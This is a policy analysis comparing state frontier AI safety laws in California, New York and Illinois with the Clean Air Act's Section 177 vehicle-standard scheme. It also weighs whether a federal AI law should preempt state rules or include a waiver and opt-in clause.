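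So far, the later laws have adopted similar definitions to California's but gone beyond its duties. A rule like Section 177 would have required matching definitions and mostly forbidden the stricter duties. A joining state could not have replaced California's 15-day reporting deadline with a 72-hour one, just as it cannot change a number in the ZEV mandate. Illinois's audit requirement might have survived, because joining states may choose their own means of enforcement and an audit checks compliance with existing duties. This is an inference from the vehicle cases, which dealt with physical products rather than safety paperwork.

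New York moved its law toward California's because its governor insisted on it, and a later governor and legislature could move it away again. California may also change its own law first. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. If California raised the threshold of 10^26 operations, New York and Illinois would keep the old one until they amended their own laws. Under Section 177, carmakers could sue over such a mismatch, as New York learned in 1998 when it kept an electric-car quota that California had dropped.

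### Section 177 and the AI laws compared

The Illinois sponsors compared AI to cars only loosely. Representative Daniel Didech cited cars, electricity and air travel as technologies that governments had made safer without banning them. The closer comparison in this table is an inference from the texts of the laws.

| Feature | Vehicle standards under Section 177 | State frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|
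| Source of authority | An act of Congress and an EPA waiver | The state's own lawmaking power, unless Congress preempts it |
| Freedom to amend | None within a standard; a state can choose programs and model years | Complete |
| Who decides | CARB writes the standard, the EPA grants the waiver and each state decides whether to join | Each state's legislature and governor |
| What triggers coverage | The sale of a new vehicle in the state | Computing power and revenue, with varying links to the state |
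| Notice to companies | At least two years before the model year | Whatever the state chooses, from about three months in California to almost 18 for the Illinois framework |
| If California repeals its rule | Other states can no longer enforce their copies | Other states' laws remain in force |
| What another adopting state adds | The vehicles sold there | Enforcement, new duties or political weight, but few new developers |

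States don't need federal permission to pass AI laws, but those laws also lack federal protection. Congress can authorize states to burden interstate commerce and did so in Section 177, so a carmaker can't win a case by arguing that New York's emission rules interfere with the national car market. An AI developer can at least try that argument against a state that regulates conduct elsewhere. Bullock expects constitutional and practical limits on how rigorously a New York agency could regulate software companies in California. The final text of New York's AI law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it survive a legal challenge.

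### More enforcers for the same developers

When a state adopts California's vehicle standards, they start to apply to cars sold in that state. In New York, those sales are about 6% of the national market.

The AI laws don't add coverage state by state in this way. Suppose a company in San Francisco trains one model above the threshold and sells access to it in every state. SB 53 has required the company to publish a safety framework since January 2026, and anyone in New York or Texas can read it. When New York's law takes effect a year later, the same company must publish a framework for the same model, so the number of covered models doesn't change.

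Illinois lawmakers defended their bill with a market-share argument. According to Dougherty, they estimated that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, which would make their laws a de facto national standard. California and the states that adopted its vehicle standards have the same share of new car sales. That share measures how much of the car market the rules can reach, whereas the AI share mostly measures how much business a developer would lose by leaving the three states to escape their laws. California alone may be enough to deter developers from leaving, particularly since most of the relevant employees live there.

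Another state's law can still extend coverage slightly. SB 53 doesn't say how closely a developer must be connected to California to be covered, and the law firm Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to companies based elsewhere. If a court disagreed, New York could still regulate a Texas developer whose model operated in New York. Connecticut's version covers any frontier developer "doing business in the state".

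Having more enforcers is the clearer benefit. Duties under each of the three main laws are cumulative with those under other laws, so a developer can owe penalties in each state. Once all three laws are in force, a large developer that illegally concealed an incident from all three states could owe up to $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. Even $7 million is only 1.4% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. But a violation would go unpunished only if all three attorneys general chose not to act, and a reluctant governor or a staff shortage is less likely to hold back all three than to hold back one.

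The stricter deadline also affects reporting in other states. From 2027, a company will have to tell New York about an incident within 72 hours, while California's law will still allow it 15 days. Once the company has written the report for New York, it has little reason to wait another 12 days to send it to California.

Having separate laws in several states also protects against the loss of any one of them. When Congress revoked the ACC II waiver, the rule became unenforceable in California and every state that had adopted it. If California repealed SB 53, or a state court struck it down, the laws in New York and Illinois would still bind the same developers. But an act of Congress could still preempt all three.

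### The argument for a California-led cascade

An opt-in cascade is the spread of one state's rule as other states choose, one by one, to adopt it. Many people now hope for one in AI. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel", although the company would prefer that the federal government lead. The full argument needs four premises:

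1. A leading state can pass a strong rule.
2. Other states will copy it.
3. Companies will then comply nationally.
4. The federal government will tolerate the result or adopt it.

The fourth depends on the federal government, which ended the car standards' protection in 2025. The other three concern states and companies, and both the history of the vehicle standards and the first year of AI laws provide evidence about them.

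### Whether California's rule is strong

California showed with cars that one state can set strict rules that a powerful industry opposes. SB 53 is a much weaker kind of rule. It requires companies to describe their safety practices in a framework and keep to it, but it doesn't set a level of safety that a model must meet. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Illinois, supposedly a follower of California, eventually made the audits law, so its rule is stronger on this point.

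SB 53 does improve on voluntary promises by letting the attorney general enforce them. AI rules could also start modestly and become stricter over decades, as California's car standards did, but this would be harder. CARB is a specialist agency that tests vehicles and can tighten a standard without going back to the legislature. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and new duties would need another bill.

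Bullock doubts that any state could do much better, because regulating this technology takes expertise and resources that only the federal government has. Illinois, for example, gave its agency no explicit power to write rules for the audits. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. California's experience with cars suggests that a state can build expertise if it persists, but CARB has had almost sixty years to do so. The first premise therefore holds for transparency rules but remains unproven for limits on what developers may build or release.

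### Whether other states will copy it

Two states, including New York, followed California with broad frontier AI laws within about nine months of SB 53's signing. By contrast, only two states had finished regulations adopting California's 1990 LEV program by early 1994. But New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill before SB 53 was signed. Governor Hochul aligned that bill with California's law, which is weaker evidence of California's influence than a new law in a state with no bill of its own.

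All the states that have adopted frontier AI laws so far are under Democratic control. Adoption of California's car standards also came to follow party lines, and frontier AI laws could likewise fail to spread to Republican-controlled states. Bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah show some Republican interest, but bills are easy to introduce, so these are weak evidence that such laws will pass there.

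There are two reasons to be more optimistic about frontier AI laws than about the vehicle standards. First, most Republican legislators in Illinois voted for the state's frontier AI law, although Illinois never adopted California's car standards, and no frontier AI law yet threatens to take a familiar product away from buyers, as ACC II did. Second, AI laws may not need to spread to as many states. Ten more adoptions would have greatly expanded the vehicle program's coverage, but ten more copies of SB 53 would bind much the same companies as the original and would matter mainly as evidence of political support.

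Such support could fade if the laws became more demanding. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's bill, but TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. States have copied a rule that leading developers accept, but they might not copy one that delayed the release of a profitable model.

### Whether companies will comply nationally

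The vehicle record is mixed. Carmakers built to one standard for most of the country under the National LEV program, but for years they could use credits from electric cars sold in California to meet other states' ZEV mandates.

AI developers have a stronger reason than automakers to comply everywhere. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, and it can't easily assess that model's risks for Californians alone. Its framework is on a public website that people in any state can read. No national average, like the one for fuel economy, lets a developer offset a safer model in California with a riskier one in Georgia.

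It is hard to tell how much of this compliance the laws have caused. According to the legislative findings in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. If a company was following its framework nationwide in 2025, its continuing to do so in 2026 is not evidence of a cascade. And if a company had little to say before, as xAI's document suggests, the law may lead it to publish a page that satisfies the statute without changing how it builds models.

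The laws can still prevent companies from quietly abandoning these practices when competition intensifies. A developer that skips an assessment required by its own framework now risks a penalty, and one that rewrites the framework has to explain the change publicly. This benefits people in every state. But a maximum fine of a few million dollars may not deter a large developer from breaking its framework when following it would mean giving up something important, such as an early release.

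Some other benefits will stay mostly in the states that pass these laws. Incident reports go to the states that require them, and all three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. Officials in Texas, for example, will learn of an incident only if the company or another government tells them. The laws' burdens may spread further. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, warns that a template designed around the largest developers also affects the smaller companies that build on their models. Those companies can be affected even if they are outside California, New York and Illinois, and most had no part in negotiating the rules.

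## Whether a federal AI law should include a waiver and opt-in clause

When states opt in to another state's rules, the arrangement lasts only if the federal government tolerates those rules or adopts them. Since May 2025, the Trump administration and members of Congress have proposed several ways to displace state AI laws, and by early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of them. The newest bills would let states keep stronger laws, but Congress has not passed those either. State AI laws have survived so far because Congress could not agree on a replacement, which protects them less than a decision to leave them alone would.

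### From a moratorium to federal minimums

The broadest proposal, part of a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. It put no federal rules in their place. Its supporters later cut the period to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and tied the ban to new federal broadband money (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). The Senate still removed it, 99 to 1. In November, Republicans tried to add a preemption clause to the annual defense bill. The Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025) published a letter opposing that attempt and a planned executive order against state AI laws. Congress passed the defense bill without the clause.

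President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and threatens to withhold federal money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress. On March 20, 2026, it published a legislative framework. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws among the framework's seven priorities. The framework asks Congress to displace state laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave states some authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

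In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise on state AI laws in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes this as "federalizing" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

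Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, with three sponsors from each party. The text, published in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force.

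The narrower clause won over some opponents of the June draft, including the consumer group Public Knowledge. But it had no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bar on state laws would start immediately and last indefinitely, while the federal system of outside assessors would take years to set up.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for minimum federal standards that states could exceed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had yet reached the House floor.

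By December 4, the leading bills had dropped preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. But only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Republicans may again ask for preemption in exchange. Compromises between full preemption and full state freedom, such as a waiver, are therefore worth examining.

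### A dispute over one word

Bullock, a legal researcher, thought the June draft's federal rules were the best yet proposed, but that its preemption clause would make the draft do more harm than good. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. But the clause's phrase "specifically regulating" had appeared in no earlier preemption law, and he expected courts to judge a state law by its effects rather than its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same logic, a state chatbot law might be preempted if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

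Out of Control's newsletter reply *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that Bullock kept leaving out the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of learned numerical weights, separate from the products built on it, and preserves state laws on anything that happens after a model is deployed. For example, a chatbot company can comply with Idaho's child safety law through filters, disclosures and account settings, without changing the model. Many such companies don't train models.

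The reply makes the stronger argument on chatbots and other consumer products, because nearly every definition in the draft depends on the model. That argument doesn't help a state that wants to regulate frontier developers, because both sides agree that the draft covered laws like SB 53. Bullock worried more about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny, and the reply doesn't address this concern.

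### Four designs and one state

Congress could divide authority over frontier AI in at least four ways.

| Design | What the federal law would provide | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Full preemption | No state may set its own duties on the listed subjects, even if they are stricter than the federal ones | The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 |
| Federal minimum | Developers must meet the federal duties, and any state may add stricter ones | The three bills of December 2026 |
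| Waiver with opt-in | No state may set its own duties, except that one named state may do so with a federal agency's approval, and other states may then adopt identical copies | Sections 209 and 177 of the Clean Air Act |
| Time-limited bar | No state may enforce its own duties for a fixed period, after which every state regains its power | The Great American AI Act draft |

Suppose the federal law repeats SB 53's duties, and Oregon wants two stricter ones. Oregon would require developers to report every critical safety incident within 24 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 usually allows, and to have an outside evaluator test each new frontier model before its release.

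Under full preemption, Oregon could impose neither duty on developers in general. If the law had the same exceptions as the July FRONTIER Act, Oregon could still demand outside tests of the AI systems its agencies buy. Oregon's attorney general could also sue a developer for breaking the federal rules, if the law allowed it. The state would have to persuade Congress to allow anything more.

A federal minimum would let Oregon enact both duties without federal permission. Developers could challenge the law in court, but not on the ground that it was stricter than the federal one.

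If Congress named California, a waiver with opt-in would leave Oregon dependent on California's choices. If California adopted both the 24-hour deadline and the testing duty, and the federal agency approved them, Oregon could copy both. If California adopted only the deadline, Oregon could copy it but could not add the testing. If California later repealed the deadline, Oregon would lose it as well, as New York lost its electric-car quota in 1998.

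If a three-year bar began in January 2027, Oregon would have to wait until January 2030. If the bar covered only enforcement, Oregon could pass its law early with a 2030 start date, but the July FRONTIER Act's phrase "adopt or enforce" would rule that out. Congress could also extend the bar before it expired.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of uniform rules worry about cases like Oregon's testing requirement. Oregon has little more than 1% of the country's people. But a developer usually trains a single model for the whole country, so a test that Oregon required before release could also hold the model back in Texas and Florida, whose residents can't vote for Oregon's legislature. Carmakers could at least sell different cars in different states. A waiver would let only one state set such a rule, but that rule could still govern the whole country even if no other state opted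 in.

Obernolte and Trahan also argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI don't stop at state lines. The federal government also has more expertise and money than the states. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, which now receives $15 million. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and revoke the licenses of lax auditors, powers that Illinois's agency lacks.

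Some decisions also depend on national security judgments that no state is equipped to make. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock treats the episode as a reason for Congress to write a proper procedure instead of leaving such decisions to improvised orders.

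### The case for leaving room for states

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed broad frontier AI laws. If the 2025 moratorium had become law, the safety frameworks that SB 53 now requires would still be voluntary. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A ceiling is especially risky if Congress rarely acts, because rules written for the models of 2026 could stay in force long after those models are obsolete.

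State laws have also given Congress wording to copy. Parts of the June draft's transparency section repeat SB 53 almost word for word. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report covering the period through June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

In his 2025 essay, Bullock argues from history that Congress should decide gradually how to divide authority over AI with the states. American cities were the first to regulate electric power, and states began taking over in 1907. In 1935, Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales but left local retail sales to the states. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it preempted state rules on fares, routes and services but left most other state aviation law alone. In both cases, Congress acted after decades of experience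 with the industry. A few years after the first airplane, nobody could have sensibly divided authority over airport noise, because modern airports did not exist yet.

Bullock therefore wants preemption to be narrow, short and matched to the federal rules that replace the state ones. He discusses a proposal by Dean Ball that would create mandatory federal transparency rules and preempt four categories of state law for three years. Bullock thinks two years might be safer, since ChatGPT came out less than three years before he wrote.

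The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of duty. A second incident deadline means some extra paperwork for a large developer, and a state that sets one doesn't decide what people elsewhere may use. Uniformity matters much more for rules that can stop or delay a release. Congress could set a federal minimum for disclosure, audits and incident reports while reserving decisions about releases for a federal agency. But it should reserve those decisions only once the agency can make them, because otherwise nobody would.

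### What the Congressional Review Act cannot reach

The Congressional Review Act let Congress revoke California's car waivers by simple majority because a federal agency, the EPA, had granted them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't depend on a federal agency's action, so no official can send it to Congress as a "rule" to be disapproved. To displace it, Congress has to pass an ordinary law, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. By Bullock's count in late 2025, Republicans would need seven Democratic votes.

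This is the main advantage that state AI laws have over California's car standards, but it has limits. The 2025 moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Such bills must concern federal spending or revenue, which is probably why the moratorium's supporters tied it to broadband money. The moratorium was so unpopular that 99 senators voted against it, and the filibuster played no part in its defeat. A Senate majority could also weaken the filibuster, as it did slightly in May 2025 when it voted to let the resolutions on California's waivers proceed.

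A waiver clause would give California a recognized role in federal law, but it would also require federal approval that state AI laws don't currently need. A later administration could refuse a new waiver, try to withdraw an existing one or delay its decision. Almost 28 months passed between CARB's vote on ACC II and the EPA's decision, about twice as long as SB 53 has existed. A delay that long could be a bigger problem for AI rules because frontier models change much faster than cars.

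### Whether Congress could protect the waivers

Congress could exempt AI waivers from the Congressional Review Act (CRA). It would have to do so expressly, since the CRA applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The CRA's exemption for the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy is a precedent. The waiver clause could state that a waiver is an order and that the CRA does not apply to it.

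Explicitly exempting waivers from the Congressional Review Act (CRA) would help protect them, but a determined Senate majority might still disregard the exemption. In 2025, the Senate voted to overturn California's waivers even though both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that they were not rules under the CRA. An explicit exemption would be much harder to ignore than their advice, but the Senate interprets its own procedures, and courts may be unable to review what it does under the CRA. An exemption also wouldn't stop an agency from withdrawing a waiver on its own.

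Congress could make the clause safer by writing California's exemption into the statute, so that the state's AI rules took effect without an agency's approval. Only another statute could then remove the exemption. But the clause would then set a federal minimum that only California could exceed, rather than provide a waiver in the usual sense, and Congress would need a reason to deny New York and Illinois the same freedom.

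### Pressure without a statute

The administration can still act against state laws that need no federal approval. The December 2025 order relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding, and MultiState reports that the White House has also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. If a state drops a bill under such pressure, the bill is lost just as if Congress had preempted it, and there is no federal decision to challenge in court. These methods work best on states whose leaders already want the administration's approval. They have not stopped California, New York or Illinois from passing frontier AI laws, but they may help explain why no Republican-controlled state has passed one.

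A federal statute could help states defend their AI rules in court. Section 177 protects states that adopt California's standards from the argument that their rules burden interstate commerce. A waiver clause for AI could give the same protection, and so could a federal minimum if Congress clearly authorized stricter state laws. A state that wants to regulate frontier AI is therefore better off with a federal minimum, which can provide this protection without requiring an agency's approval. A waiver would help such a state mainly when the realistic alternative is full preemption.

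### What an AI waiver clause would have to change

The July FRONTIER Act's section on state laws contains no waiver, and the sponsors' summary of the June draft mentions none. Trahan's office compared the June draft to the Clean Air Act, but it was referring to shared enforcement. Under that draft, state attorneys general could have opted in to receive developers' confidential reports and then enforced the federal rules. Since another state's copy of California's AI rules would mainly add an enforcer, this opt-in would provide most of what a Section 177 clause would offer for AI.

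The Clean Air Act's waiver test would also be hard for a state to meet with AI rules. California has to show that it needs its car standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", and the smog in Los Angeles has usually been enough. The risk of an AI catastrophe is no greater in California than in Ohio. In 2019, the EPA made the same argument about climate change to justify withdrawing California's waiver for greenhouse gas limits. An AI clause would need a different test, such as requiring that the state's rules be at least as protective as the federal ones and that developers can comply with both.

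Congress would then have to choose which state could set its own rules. The Clean Air Act did this by setting a cutoff date rather than naming California. A similar clause for AI with a cutoff of October 1, 2025, would cover only California, while a cutoff of January 1, 2026, would also cover New York. Neither date would cover Illinois, whose audit requirement goes beyond both states' laws. Illinois would lose that requirement unless California adopted it first.

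The identical-standards condition would also need to be looser. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to a California office, so another state could not sensibly copy it word for word. The clause would have to let states substitute their own agencies while keeping the definitions, deadlines and duties the same.

Any clause that bars state rules, with or without a waiver, also needs a provision for what happens if the federal rules disappear. The July FRONTIER Act would have had a new Commerce Department official write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license outside assessors. Those regulations would be rules under the Congressional Review Act, so a later Congress could cancel them by simple majority and prevent the department from reissuing anything substantially the same. The ban on state rules would remain because it is part of the statute. States have been in a similar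 position with cars since February 2026, when the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards but the ban on states writing their own stayed in place. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked the sponsors not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready. Congress could extend that principle by making preemption end if those replacements are no longer in force.
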